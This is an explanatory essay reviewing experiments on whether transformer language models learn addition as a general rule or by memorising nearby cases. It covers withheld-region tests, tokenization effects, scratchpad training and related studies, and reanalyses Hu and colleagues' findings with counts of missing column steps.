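# Do transformers do arithmetic by cases or by rules, and does rule-following fine-tuning change it?

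## What it means to add by cases or by rules

Transformers are the neural networks behind ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and nearly every other large language model. They learn to add from examples, and researchers have tested whether they learn a procedure that works on any numbers or only how to solve problems close to those they have seen in training. Addition suits this test because the correct procedure is short and well known, answers are easy to check, and an experimenter can list every problem in a range and choose which ones the network sees. In *Case-Based or Rule-Based*, Hu, Tang and colleagues (2024) called the first outcome rule-based reasoning and the second case-based reasoning. They concluded that transformers work by cases, and proposed a remedy called rule-following fine-tuning, which trains a model to recite an explicit procedure and carry it out line by line.

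### How a transformer comes to answer a sum

A transformer reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are chunks from a fixed vocabulary, such as words, pieces of words, digits or runs of digits. It converts each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention lets every position use information from the positions before it. The network then outputs the probability that each token in the vocabulary comes next. Software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the network again. A model that completes "47 + 48 =" with "95" is predicting the next piece of text, as it would in any other sentence.

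How numbers are split into tokens affects the task. Meta's Llama 3 8B has a single token for each number up to about 1,000, so it receives 47 as one token rather than as a 4 followed by a 7. OpenAI's GPT-5 splits a long number into groups of three digits. Experimenters who want each digit to be its own token have to separate the digits themselves, for instance with spaces.

Training happens in two stages. In pre-training, the network predicts the next token across a very large body of text, and an algorithm adjusts its weights after each batch to make the right token more probable. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of examples of one task, here a few hundred or a few thousand sums. The experimenter chooses all the fine-tuning sums but rarely knows which sums were in the pre-training text, and this causes problems later.

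In the *direct answer* format, each training example contains only the problem and the result. In the *scratchpad* format, the model writes intermediate steps before the result but doesn't state the rule behind them. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) introduced the scratchpad in *Show Your Work* because a transformer has a fixed number of layers and so does a fixed amount of computation before each token, however hard the problem. Writing intermediate steps lets the model do more computation before it answers, and the text stores the partial results. Their example for 29 + 57 has a line for 9 + 7, giving 6 and a carry of 1, then a line for 2 + 5 + 1, giving 8 and no carry, and then the result, 86.

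To measure what the model has learned, the experimenter tests it on examples held back from training. These are usually chosen by a random split, in which all the examples are shuffled and divided into a training part and a test part. Hu and colleagues took every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, which makes 10,000 sums, and in their random-split runs trained on 70% of them. The other 30% are new to the model in the sense that fine-tuning never included them.

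### Column addition, taken apart

Schools teach us to add 47 + 48 column by column. In the units column, 7 + 8 = 15, so we write 5 and carry 1. In the tens column, 4 + 4 = 8, and the carried 1 makes 9, so we write 9. No columns remain, so the answer is 95.

In symbols, number the columns from the right, starting at 0. Let aᵢ and bᵢ be the digits in column i and cᵢ the carry coming into it, with c₀ = 0. Then

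sᵢ = aᵢ + bᵢ + cᵢ

The digit to write in column i is the remainder when sᵢ is divided by 10. The next carry, cᵢ₊₁, is 1 if sᵢ is 10 or more and 0 otherwise.

Anything that runs this procedure needs a table of digit sums, a place to store the carry, and a loop that moves one column to the left each time and stops at the end. There are 100 ordered pairs of digits and two possible carries, so 200 facts cover every column of every sum. But the number of pairs to add grows a hundredfold with each extra digit, from 10,000 for numbers below 100 to ten billion for numbers below 100,000. Somebody who knows the 200 facts and the loop can add the longer numbers without learning any more facts.

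Column addition works from the last digit to the first, but a model giving a direct answer has to write the first digit first. Changing the last digit of an input by one can change the first digit of the answer. For example, 4,999 + 5,000 = 9,999, but 4,999 + 5,001 = 10,000. The model must therefore work out the whole chain of carries before it writes anything. A scratchpad removes this difficulty because it lets the model work from right to left.

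Correct sums are therefore not evidence that a network adds the way children do. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes experiments in which transformers learning addition got the most significant digit right first and the lower digits later, the reverse of what one would expect from a learner that masters the units column and builds up from there. The order of learning is not the order of calculation, but it suggests that the transformers use a method other than the one taught in school.

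### What Hu and colleagues mean by the two terms

Hu and colleagues define reasoning by cases or by rules by how a model behaves when its training data change. A model reasons by cases if removing training examples similar to a test problem lowers its accuracy on that problem. It reasons by rules if its accuracy holds after the removal, provided the remaining examples still contain what the rule requires, including at least every token in the test. They explicitly set aside the meaning of "case-based reasoning" in older artificial intelligence research, where it referred to a program that stores solved problems and retrieves the most similar one.

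Reasoning by rules also takes some memorisation. Adding 42 and 57 by columns requires the facts that 2 + 7 = 9 and 4 + 5 = 9. Hu and colleagues call such elementary facts *unit rules*. If a model gets 42 + 57 right only because that exact sum was in its training data, its unit rule is the whole sum. The two kinds of reasoner therefore differ in how much they memorise. A model counts as reasoning by rules if the set of unit rules it requires is finite and a training set of reasonable size can easily cover it.

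Taken literally, a model that had memorised every sum of two numbers below 100 would meet this criterion, since 10,000 examples cover them all and Hu and colleagues put no figure on "reasonable". The criterion rules out memorisation only when the numbers can grow, because the table of whole sums then grows too, while the 200 column facts stay at 200. It is probably best read as requiring that the stock of facts stay fixed as the problems get bigger.

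Psychologists had long drawn a similar distinction between people who classify by a rule and people who classify by resemblance to remembered examples. Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths (2021) turned it into a test for machines in *Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems*. Suppose a learner sees a green diamond called a "dax", and a purple diamond and a purple circle both called "feps", and must then name a green circle. Colour alone explains all the labels, so a rule-follower answers "dax". A learner that goes by overall resemblance has no clear answer, since the green circle shares its colour with the dax and its shape with one of the feps. Dasgupta and colleagues treat the difference as a continuum, and in a simple two-dimensional version of the task, small neural networks fell between a pure rule model and a pure resemblance model. They also point out that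 how a learner extends the examples depends on its built-in biases, because the examples alone never settle it.

### Four ways to get every answer right

The same continuum exists for sums, and four points on it are worth having in mind.

The most extreme way to add by cases is to use a **full lookup table**, which has an entry for every pair of numbers in the range and requires no calculation. Nye and colleagues remark that a transformer may be large enough to memorise the solutions to all inputs up to a certain size.

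Another method is **interpolation between neighbours**. A solver that has seen 47 + 47 = 94 can work out 47 + 48 by adding one to get 95. This method needs a known sum close by, and it gets less reliable as the distance grows.

A **patchwork of partial rules** is a collection of fragments that each narrow down the answer, with no single procedure that produces it. For 47 + 48, one fragment might restrict the result to the nineties and another might use the 7 and the 8 to restrict it to numbers ending in 5, which leaves only 95. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) found components of this sort in Llama 3 8B, including one that responds to subtractions whose result lies between 150 and 180. They called the collection a "bag of heuristics".

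A **general algorithm**, at the far end, works for any numbers. Column addition is the familiar one, but another way is to add remainders. *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes a component of Llama 3.1 8B that computes 6 + 8 by finding the sum's remainders after division by 2, 5, 10 and so on in parallel, and then combining them.

All four can score 100% on a random split. The algorithm obviously can, and the interpolator can because almost every test pair has a neighbour in the training set. A typical pair on the grid of sums has eight immediate neighbours, and with 70% of the grid in training, the chance that all eight are missing is 0.3⁸, or about one in 15,000. A test set of 3,000 sums would probably contain no such pair. The patchwork passes as long as its fragments together cover the range, and a random sample of the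 range provides plenty of examples for learning them.

A lookup table filled only from the training sums has no entries for the test sums, so it cannot answer them when the sums are split at random. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) reports this pattern in modular addition, where sums wrap round to zero at a fixed number, in this case 113. A transformer trained on 60% of the pairs soon answered nearly all of those correctly but failed on the rest, which it mastered only much later in training. A lookup table can pass a random-split test only if the missing entries came from somewhere else, which in practice means pre-training. That is quite plausible for sums below 100.

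Random splits are a weak test outside arithmetic too. They were the standard test in language processing for decades, and Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022), in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP*, collect many cases in which models with excellent scores turned out to rely on simple heuristics or on memory. Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, measured the effect. On one task, detecting whether two adjacent words in a sentence had been swapped, a classifier made 80% fewer errors than random guessing when they split the data at random, but 45% fewer on new sentences from similar books.

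### Tests that tell them apart

Separating the four requires *out-of-distribution* test problems, which differ from the training examples in some systematic way rather than being new draws from the same pool. The experimenter can withhold a whole region of the grid, so that test sums in the middle of it have no close neighbours in training. Hu and colleagues base their diagnosis mainly on this test, in which accuracy collapsed inside the withheld block.

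The experimenter can also lengthen the numbers. *Length generalization* means solving problems longer than any in training, such as adding numbers of more than L digits after training on numbers of up to L digits. Nye and colleagues, for instance, trained on one to eight digits and tested on nine and ten. A third option is to change the notation, for example by replacing digits with letters, which preserves the structure of addition but makes memorized ordinary sums useless. The table gives the expected results for a pure form of each solver.

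| Solver | Random split | Withheld region | Longer numbers | New symbols for digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full lookup table | Passes if it already holds the test sums | Passes only if pre-training supplied the region | Fails | Fails until it has a new table |
| Interpolation | Passes | Fails away from the edges | Fails | Fails until it has new neighbours |
| Patchwork | Passes | Depends on which fragments the region was needed to learn | Usually fails | Fails where fragments depend on the old digits |
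| General algorithm | Passes | Passes if the unit rules remain in training | Passes, apart from slips | Passes once it knows which symbol is which digit |

The slips in the bottom row are more likely to spoil a sum the longer it is. If a network runs the right procedure but errs with probability p at each risky step, independently of the others, it gets a sum with n such steps right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1%, that is 82% for 20 steps and 37% for 100. *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026) reports roughly this pattern in the carrying errors of several leading models of 2025, at columns that sum to 9 or 10, where a wrong carry is easiest to make. A gradual decline in accuracy with length is therefore compatible with a model executing a rule imperfectly, but a sudden drop just past the longest training examples is harder to explain that way.

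The remaining option is to trace which components inside the network produce the answer. *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 along two parallel paths, one estimating the rough size of the answer and the other computing its last digit. Asking the model is no substitute for tracing. When asked how it had reached 95, Claude described carrying the 1 instead of these two paths.

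Unless researchers inspect the network's internals, a failed test shows only that accuracy on these sums depends on those training examples. Several mechanisms could produce that dependence. For example, a network could carry out column addition correctly but never have seen 4 + 4 with an incoming carry. It would miss 47 + 48 and every other sum that needs the same step, and its errors would form a patch on the grid, much as an interpolator's would. A failed test is therefore not enough to show that a "case-based" network looks up the nearest example.

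Passing the test is even less conclusive, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge. The model may depend on examples other than those next to the test sum on the grid, in which case the experimenter has withheld the wrong ones. Pre-training may also have included the withheld sums, or left the network with tendencies that happen to suit this one task and notation. Failure is therefore evidence for cases, but rules are only one of several explanations for success. The argument for rules has to rest on models that can also handle longer numbers and unfamiliar symbols.

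## Withholding a block of neighbouring sums from training

Hu and colleagues ran their test on five small tasks. Each task takes two whole numbers, a and b, so each problem can be plotted as a point on a grid.

The simplest task is ordinary addition, with a and b from 0 to 99. Modular addition takes numbers from 0 to 112 and wraps round at 113, so 60 + 70 gives 17. Base-9 addition is ordinary addition in base-9 notation, where 8 + 1 = 10. Another task asks for a + 2b + 3. Hu and colleagues call it linear regression, though the constants never change and the model only has to learn one fixed function. The last task is a word problem about rabbits and chickens. The question gives the number of legs (a) and heads (b), and the model must find the number of rabbits, (a − 2b)/2, and chickens, (4b − a)/2. For example, 28 legs and 10 heads mean 4 rabbits and 6 chickens. The grids for the number tasks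 hold 10,000 to 13,000 points. The word problem's grid has about 5,000, because the number of legs must be between two and four times the number of heads.

They mainly tested the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters (adjustable weights). They fine-tuned a separate copy on each task in the direct answer format for 100 epochs (passes through the training set). When they trained on a random 70% of a grid, GPT-2 answered all of the remaining 30% correctly on every task.

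They then changed only the choice of training problems. For ordinary addition, they withheld every sum in which both numbers are from 40 to 60. These 441 sums form a 21 by 21 square on the grid of problems, leaving 9,559 for training, over 2,500 more than in the random split. Every number in the test still occurs in training. For example, 47 appears 79 times as the first number, once with each partner outside the withheld range. The answers also occur in training, where 20 + 80 and 39 + 61 both still give 100. But no training problem pairs two numbers from the withheld range. Because the square lies on the grid's diagonal, the reverse of each withheld sum is withheld too, so both 47 + 48 and 48 + 47 are missing.

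Hu and colleagues sampled ten answers to each sum from GPT-2 and mapped the share that were correct. GPT-2 did well near the edges of the square but failed further in, which produced a dark patch on the map that they call a hole. Accuracy dropped in this way on all five tasks.

Interpolation between neighbouring sums would produce such a map. The sum in the middle, 50 + 50, is eleven steps from the nearest training sums, such as 39 + 50 and 61 + 50, while a sum at the edge is one step from a training sum. A solver that used the column facts could still do the missing sums, provided it could apply a fact learned in one column to another. The square removes every sum with a 4 in both tens places, so the solver would have to learn 4 + 4 from the units column.

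### Attempts to make the hole go away

Hu and colleagues changed the set-up in several ways to test whether the hole was an accident of the original design. When they withheld three squares at random positions, with sides between 20 and 40, holes appeared again. A square off the diagonal leaves some of its sums in training with the numbers swapped, so a model that had learned that a + b equals b + a could get part of the square right. They don't report checking for this, though it would have been an easy second test of what GPT-2 had learned.

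GPT-2 scored 100% on the withheld sums when the square had a side of 10, which withholds 121 sums, but its accuracy fell as the side grew to 20, 30 and 40. Interpolation also predicts this, because larger squares leave more sums far from the training data. The share of withheld sums more than five steps from the nearest training sum rises from one in 121 at side 10 to 27% at side 20 and 57% at side 40. This is probably the best evidence in the set, because it ties the failures to distance and not just to the absence of some sums from training.

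Withholding the square also makes the numbers from 40 to 60 somewhat rarer in training than the others. To test whether this imbalance caused the hole, Hu and colleagues repeated some of the training sums until all numbers and digits were about equally common, but the hole remained. Training for too long did not cause it either. After one or two epochs GPT-2 could hardly add at all, inside the square or outside, and the hole was present from about the fourth epoch, when the model had learned the training sums.

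More data did not seem to help either. The researchers extended the range of a and b to 200 and then to 500, which gives 25 times as many sums, and still found holes. But they enlarged the withheld square in proportion, to a side of 100 for the largest range, so its centre was 51 steps from the nearest training sum instead of 11. A model that can generalise only ten steps from its training sums would do worse on the larger square, even if it had learned more elsewhere. Keeping the side at 20 in the larger grid would have better tested whether more data leads the model to learn a rule.

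GPT-2-medium, with 355 million parameters, also had holes. It generally did better than the smaller model on squares of side 20 and above, and somewhat worse at side 10. A GPT-2 trained from random weights only on base-9 addition had holes too, although it scored above 98% on a random split. Hu and colleagues also found holes in very small transformers trained on modular addition, under conditions in which other researchers had seen such networks learn a general method.

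### What GPT-2 could see of a number

GPT-2 probably did not receive the separate digits that column addition requires. Its tokenizer gives frequent strings their own tokens, and the blog post *Integer tokenization is insane* (2023) shows that these include every whole number up to 521. Nothing in Hu and colleagues' description suggests that they put spaces between the digits, so 47 + 48 presumably reached GPT-2 as one token for each number and one for the plus sign, and the answer was also a single token. The post concludes that the model has to memorise such sums, because the usual algorithm cannot run on numbers that are not split into digits.

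That conclusion goes too far, because pre-training gives each symbol a good deal of structure. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to read properties of a number from the list of values GPT-2 uses to represent that number's token. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, the probe scored 99.9 for the last digit. It did no better than guessing for the remainder after division by 9, so this kind of probe does not succeed on every property.

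GPT-2 also has some information about the size of numbers. In *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023), it completed the second year in a span of years, and it gave high probability to two-digit endings later than the starting year, with a sharp cutoff below them. A pretrained GPT-2 therefore has information about the last digits of 47 and 48 and about which is larger, even though the two numbers are separate symbols, so "neighbouring" sums are neighbours for the model as well as for the experimenter.

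None of this means that GPT-2 used the digits when it added. Fu and colleagues warn that a network may not use the structure found in its representations. Their training runs also suggest that we are unlikely to find rules where each number is a single token. They trained transformers of 300 million parameters from scratch on addition alone. When the numbers had up to nine digits and were split into several tokens, every run learned to add unseen numbers almost perfectly. With sums below 1,000, where each number was one token, the outcome depended on the optimizer (the algorithm that adjusts the weights) and the random starting point. Under one common optimizer, one run suddenly began to get unseen sums right well into training, and another never did.

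Their explanation is that when a number spans several tokens, the network must compute each chunk of the answer as a remainder, with a carry from the chunk to its right, and this pushes it towards a general method. Single-token sums don't create this pressure. If that is right, Hu and colleagues gave GPT-2 the kind of input that least encourages a rule, and part of the hole may come from the tokenizer.

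Their larger models allow a rough check, because these split numbers differently. As Singh and Strouse (2024) set out in *Tokenization counts*, Llama 2 has one token per digit, while GPT-3.5 cuts long numbers into chunks of three digits and has a single token for anything shorter. (Developers still disagree about this. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen models use single digits, unlike Llama 3.)

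### Larger models in base 9

For these models Hu and colleagues used base-9 addition, which is less likely than decimal addition to have appeared in pre-training. They first trained Llama-2-7B, Meta's seven-billion-parameter model of 2023, from random weights to exclude any influence from pre-training. With the usual square of side 20 withheld, the model got 30.2% of the withheld sums right, compared with 92% on a random split. The 30.2% is roughly the share of withheld sums that lie within two steps of the square's edge.

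The 92% weakens the comparison, since a model that cannot master the random split has not learned the task properly. Hu and colleagues attribute it to overfitting, because a network this large can memorise 10,000 sums without learning anything general. They therefore extended the range to 700 and the side of the square to 140. The model then reached 100% on a random split but still failed on much of the square.

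The model usually went wrong when both numbers had a 4 in the leftmost of three places. In base 9, it correctly answered 400 + 388 with 788 but gave 500 for 400 + 400 instead of 800. Hu and colleagues take this as a sign that it relied on nearby sums and got the distance wrong, since 400 comes right after 388. But the withheld square runs from 341 to 516 in base 9, so it contains every sum of two numbers in the four hundreds, and the model was never trained on 4 + 4 in that column. A network that learns digit facts separately for each column would make the same mistakes without relying on nearby sums.

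Pretrained Llama-2-7B, by contrast, had no obvious hole in the withheld square after fine-tuning on base-9 addition. Its accuracy dropped along certain diagonals of the grid, where all the sums have the same total, both in the withheld square and in the training region. Missing neighbours would not cause errors among the training sums, so the model seems to have trouble with particular answers or carries.

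Hu and colleagues offer another result as evidence against a rule. On base-9 numbers longer than those it had trained on, the model got 91.9% right at four digits, 74.1% at five and 51.5% at six. They conclude that it had learned shortcuts that work for one length but no rule that extends to others. The figures can equally support the opposite view, because a model relying only on neighbouring sums should fail almost completely at the first new length, and this one still got over 90% right. But a constant error rate per digit doesn't fit the figures either. The accuracy per digit that would produce these scores falls from about 98% to 94% and then 90%, so if the model is following a procedure, some part of it becomes less reliable as the numbers get longer.

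Hu and colleagues then replaced the base-9 digits 0 to 8 with the letters A to I, so that 1 + 8 = 10 became B + I = BA. The arithmetic is unchanged, but the model is very unlikely to have met such sums in pre-training. It learned the training sums to nearly 100%, but this time a hole of low accuracy appeared in the withheld block. The researchers infer that pre-training gave Llama tendencies that suit addition in familiar digits, not a general ability to learn rules.

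This is the most persuasive of their results on larger models, though it leaves one problem unresolved. Llama's tokenizer keeps digits separate but can merge letters into longer tokens, so the letter version may have been harder to read as well as less familiar. Hu and colleagues mention tokenization differences but set them aside. Putting spaces between the letters would have solved this.

Hu and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5, the largest model in this series, for a single epoch on sums of numbers up to 700. They withheld a square of side 300, which is 18.5% of the grid. The model scored 97.5% on a sample of the withheld sums, compared with 99.98% on a random split. The errors clustered in one part of the square, and Hu and colleagues count this as a hole and as evidence of case-based reasoning.

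| Model | Start | Task and range | Digits visible? | Withheld square | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Pretrained | Five tasks, mostly up to about 100 | Probably not | Hole | 100% |
| GPT-2 | Random weights | Base 9, below 100 | Probably not | Hole | Over 98% |
| Llama-2-7B | Random weights | Base 9, below 100 | Yes | 30.2% | 92% |
| Llama-2-7B | Random weights | Base 9, below 700 | Yes | Fails on much of it | 100% |
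| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained | Base 9 | Yes | No clear hole | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Pretrained | Base 9 in letters | Uncertain | Hole | – |
| GPT-3.5 | Pretrained | Base 9, below 700 | No, for numbers being added | 97.5% | 99.98% |

The table shows that the tokenizer cannot fully explain the results. Llama trained from random weights received each digit as a separate token and failed on the withheld sums, while GPT-3.5 received each number as a single token and nearly always succeeded. Pre-training seems to matter more, at least when the notation is familiar.

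It is hard to justify calling GPT-3.5's result case-based. Its error rate in the square was over a hundred times the rate on a random split, so withholding the sums did make a difference. But about 87% of the square lies more than ten steps from any training sum, and even if every error fell among the sums more than a hundred steps away, the model would have got nearly four in five of those right. Hu and colleagues' definition requires that removing similar examples "significantly" affect accuracy, and a loss of 2.5 percentage points on a square of this size is small. GPT-3.5 is also unlikely to have simply memorised base-9 sums in pre-training, since a version of it got about 9% of three-digit base-9 sums right when they tested it without giving any examples.

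Separate work by Singh and Strouse gives reason to doubt that GPT-3.5 adds by matching sums to similar ones it remembers. They gave it sums of seven- to nine-digit numbers. When the answer was longer than both inputs, so that the three-digit chunks no longer lined up, accuracy fell to about 8%. The wrong answers followed a pattern, with the first three digits right and the fourth wrong. Singh and Strouse regard this as a sign of a flawed algorithm, because loose matching to remembered problems should produce more scattered errors.

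### Can the claim still fail?

Hu and colleagues maintain that their conclusion holds for both models whose results seem not to fit it. For pretrained Llama, they point to the possibilities mentioned earlier, that they withheld the wrong sums or that pre-training helped. For GPT-3.5, they argue that stronger models can use cases further away.

Any of these may be true, but together they mean that no test result could count against the claim, because a hole would support it and a missing hole could always be explained by saying that the experimenter withheld the wrong cases. Every learner depends on some of its training data, so if "similar" can mean whatever turns out to matter, every learner works "by cases" and the term no longer distinguishes some learners from others.

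The claim becomes testable again once someone defines "similar" in advance. The obvious measure is distance on the grid, which Hu and colleagues started with. By that measure, GPT-2 depends on similar cases and GPT-3.5 mostly does not. "Similar" could also mean having the same digits in the same columns, but a network that depends on such cases may only be missing a unit rule, which a solver that works by rules also needs.

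The letter experiment is a better test because its result could have counted against Hu and colleagues' idea that pre-training only supplies habits for familiar notation. That idea would have looked weak if Llama had solved the withheld square of sums with letters as it did with digits. Llama did not, which supports the narrower claim that this pretrained model's success did not carry over to a new notation.

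It is also unclear what a failure on this test can show. Ootani (2026), in *Input Pathways Shape Few-Shot, Not Zero-Shot, Binding in Tiny Transformers*, used a version of the withheld-region test on transformers with only 6,000 to 10,000 parameters. In one task, the networks had to move a value on by one in a short cycle, with 30% of the moves missing from training, and they memorised the moves they saw. Ootani points out that even when the input fully determines the right answer in such a test, the training data may not single out the rule, because a lookup table fits those data just as well.

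The same is true of Hu and colleagues' grids. Correct addition fits the 9,559 training sums perfectly, but so does a function that adds correctly outside the square and gives nonsense inside it. Nothing in training penalises the second function. A hole therefore shows which of many possible solutions a particular network tends to learn, not that transformers are unable to represent or learn correct addition. That tendency might change with the network's design.

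### A transformer with periodic functions built in

Dong, Li and colleagues (2025) found such a change with *FANformer*, a transformer with one alteration to attention. An ordinary transformer multiplies each position's values by a matrix of weights and then works out which positions should exchange information. Before this multiplication, FANformer passes the values through a layer that outputs the sines and cosines of some weighted combinations, along with other weighted combinations left unchanged. This makes it easier for the network to represent anything that repeats at regular intervals, as last digits do.

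The withheld-square test was also run on modular addition and on the function a + 2b + 3, using two pretrained models of about one billion parameters each. One was OLMo-1B, an openly available transformer, and the other was a FANformer built on the same design. After 500 epochs of fine-tuning, both had learned the training problems almost perfectly. OLMo's accuracy in the middle of the square was close to zero, while FANformer showed no obvious drop in accuracy inside the square on either task.

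The OLMo result is a useful confirmation from a different group, on a pretrained transformer eight times the size of the smallest GPT-2. The FANformer result is harder to interpret. Dong and colleagues say that their model has a stronger tendency to learn underlying rules. But modular addition is periodic, and even for a + 2b + 3 the last digit of the answer repeats every ten steps in a and every five in b. An architecture that favours periodic functions will fill in a missing square on such tasks because they happen to have periodic structure. Hu and colleagues used the same argument to explain away pretrained Llama's success in ordinary digits, and it applies at least as strongly here. Dong and colleagues did not test longer numbers or letters, which might have distinguished the two explanations. Their experiment does establish that a fairly small change in architecture can remove the hole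 when the training problems stay the same.

### Similar examples in the prompt

Hu and colleagues also adapted their test to in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in its prompt without any change to its weights. They gave GPT-3.5 three-digit base-9 sums that it rarely solved unaided, and ten examples with the steps written out. Five examples were random, and the researchers made the other five by replacing a digit in the test problem. They kept 14 test problems on which the examples had raised accuracy by more than 80%, then masked every possible combination of examples within each group of five and calculated each example's contribution from the results.

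In all 14 cases, the similar examples contributed more than the random ones. Hu and colleagues conclude that the model finds shortcuts in similar cases rather than extracting the rule. They add that this may hold only for unfamiliar tasks, since even dissimilar examples may elicit an ability the model already has.

The result is clear, but it doesn't distinguish well between cases and rules. Replacing one digit leaves the other columns mostly unchanged, so a similar example shows most of the steps needed for the test problem. Base-9 addition has 162 column facts, counting both values of the carry, and ten three-digit examples can show at most 30 of them. A solver that could carry out the procedure but was unreliable on the column facts would also benefit more from examples containing the facts it needs. A better test would compare similar examples with ones that contain the test problem's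 digit pairs only in different columns.

An earlier study, *Transformers generalize differently from information stored in context vs weights* (Chan, Dasgupta and colleagues, 2022), seems to reach the opposite conclusion about weights. Chan and colleagues adapted the "dax" and "feps" test from Dasgupta and colleagues. They trained transformers from scratch on artificial items with two features, only one of which was needed to predict the label, and then presented a combination of features that the transformers had not seen. When the transformers had learned the labels in training, so that the information was in their weights, they always followed the predictive feature, as a rule-follower would. When the same information came as examples in the prompt, they chose each of the two most similar examples' labels about equally often.

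Chan and colleagues find that generalization from weights is rule-based, while Hu and colleagues find that it is case-based. The two findings are compatible because "rule" means different things in them. In Chan and colleagues' task, the rule is to attend to one feature and ignore the other, which is about the simplest boundary a network could draw between the labels. In Hu and colleagues' addition task, every answer depends on both numbers, and the network has to combine them correctly for a pair it has never seen together. Transformers may well prefer simple boundaries without that preference helping them combine the numbers.

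The two studies agree better on learning from the prompt. Chan and colleagues also tested language models pretrained on web text, using words for shapes and colours, and nonsense words for labels. A model with 70 billion parameters was partly rule-based, one with 7 billion was less so, and one with 1 billion relied almost entirely on resemblance. Enlarging transformers trained from scratch on artificial items did not make them more rule-based, but training them on sequences that required a rule did. Chan and colleagues suspect that natural language provides similar training, since so much of it follows rules, and that only larger models benefit from it. They could not test how large pretrained models generalise from information in their weights, because that required controlling the pre-training data. The withheld squares are a partial test of this for addition. GPT-3.5 did far better on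 them than GPT-2, though the two models differ in pre-training and tokenizer as well as in size.

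## Whether writing out the steps removes the dependence

Scratchpad training, in which the model writes out its steps, seems like it should help with sums that have no close neighbours in the training data. These sums still break down into column steps that the model has practised many times on other sums.

Before Hu and colleagues' work, Nye and colleagues had found some evidence that writing out the steps helps. They fine-tuned models of 2 million to 1 billion parameters on 100,000 additions of numbers with up to eight digits, with spaces between the digits. Above a certain size, models that wrote their steps in a scratchpad learned to add numbers of these lengths, while even the largest model that answered directly did not. On nine- and ten-digit numbers, the direct-answer models failed completely, and the scratchpad models did better the larger they were. Nye and colleagues suggested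 that a scratchpad may help by allowing extra computation, and also because each written step is a definite token, which makes small inaccuracies inside the network less likely to build up. They tested whether the models could generalize to longer numbers, but did not test them on problems whose close neighbours had been withheld from training.

### The hole turns into triangles

Hu and colleagues repeated the withheld-square test on ordinary addition after training GPT-2 and GPT-2-medium with scratchpads. For each column, the model writes the two digits, the incoming carry and the resulting digit. It then writes the remaining digits of both numbers, the result so far and the new carry.

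For squares of side 20, 30 and 40, accuracy was much higher with the scratchpad than with direct answers. It also stayed fairly level as the square grew, whereas accuracy with direct answers fell sharply. At side 10, however, GPT-2 got every withheld sum right with direct answers but not with a scratchpad.

The errors also moved at side 20, from the middle of the square to two triangles, one small and one large, where accuracy was close to zero. The long side of each triangle ran along a line where a column starts to produce a carry. Distance from the training sums no longer explains the errors, because sums such as 49 + 50 lie outside the triangles even though that sum is ten steps from its nearest training sum.

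Hu and colleagues explain the pattern with three examples:

| Sum | Units column | Tens column | Does training show the tens-column step? | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 42 + 43 | 2 + 3 + 0 = 5, no carry | 4 + 4 + 0 = 8, no carry | Yes, but only in the units column | Right |
| 47 + 48 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 4 + 4 + 1 = 9, no carry | No | Wrong |
| 57 + 58 | 7 + 8 + 0 = 15, write 5, carry 1 | 5 + 5 + 1 = 11, write 1, carry 1 | No | Wrong |

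They conclude that the model succeeds when every step of the scratchpad has appeared in training and fails otherwise. In their view, even a scratchpad cannot teach a transformer to reason by rules.

### Counting the missing steps

Hu and colleagues do not report how many steps were missing from training, so the count below is derived from the design of the experiment.

The possible steps are the 200 column facts, each a pair of digits with an incoming carry of 0 or 1. Withholding every sum of two numbers from 40 to 60 means that the tens column in training never contains 4 + 4, 4 + 5, 5 + 4 or 5 + 5, with or without a carry. These pairs still appear in the units column, in sums such as 14 + 24, but nothing is ever carried into that column. Training therefore includes 196 of the 200 steps and omits only 4 + 4 + 1, 4 + 5 + 1, 5 + 4 + 1 and 5 + 5 + 1.

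Of the 100 pairs of units digits, 45 add up to 10 or more and produce a carry. Each missing step therefore affects 45 withheld sums, so the four together affect 180 of the 441. A solver that knew the other 196 steps and could use them in any column would get the remaining 261 sums (59%) right.

On the grid, those 180 sums form four triangles of equal size. The triangle for 4 + 4 + 1 stands alone and matches the small one that Hu and colleagues report. The other three surround 55 sums that need 5 + 5 without an incoming carry, such as 52 + 53. They form a single large triangle only if those 55 sums are included, and its long side is the line where the total reaches 100. Hu and colleagues describe a large triangle in that position, so GPT-2 presumably failed on sums like 52 + 53 as well.

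If so, Hu and colleagues' explanation has a problem, because training does contain 5 + 5 + 0, in the units column of sums like 15 + 25. They say that GPT-2 fails in the large triangle because training never included 5 + 5 in the tens column, where it sends a carry to the hundreds. But training never included 4 + 4 in the tens column either, and they attribute GPT-2's success on 42 + 43 to the many other places where 4 + 4 = 8 occurs. GPT-2 seems to have applied facts from the units column to the tens column only when the step produced no carry. Neither a single table of facts for all columns nor a separate table for each column would give that result.

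The same count for the other squares, assuming that all are centred on 50 + 50, gives predictions to set against the reported accuracies:

| Side of square | Withheld sums | Sums that need a step absent from training | Accuracy if only those sums fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 121 | 0 | 100% |
| 20 | 441 | 180 | 59% |
| 30 | 961 | 180 | 81% |
| 40 | 1,681 | 720 | 57% |

At side 10, no step is missing from the training data. Even 4 + 4 + 1 still appears in 20 sums, including 44 + 46. Yet this is where GPT-2 did worse with the scratchpad than without it, so missing steps cannot explain all the errors. Some may be simple mistakes, since a scratchpad has many more tokens to get wrong than a direct answer.

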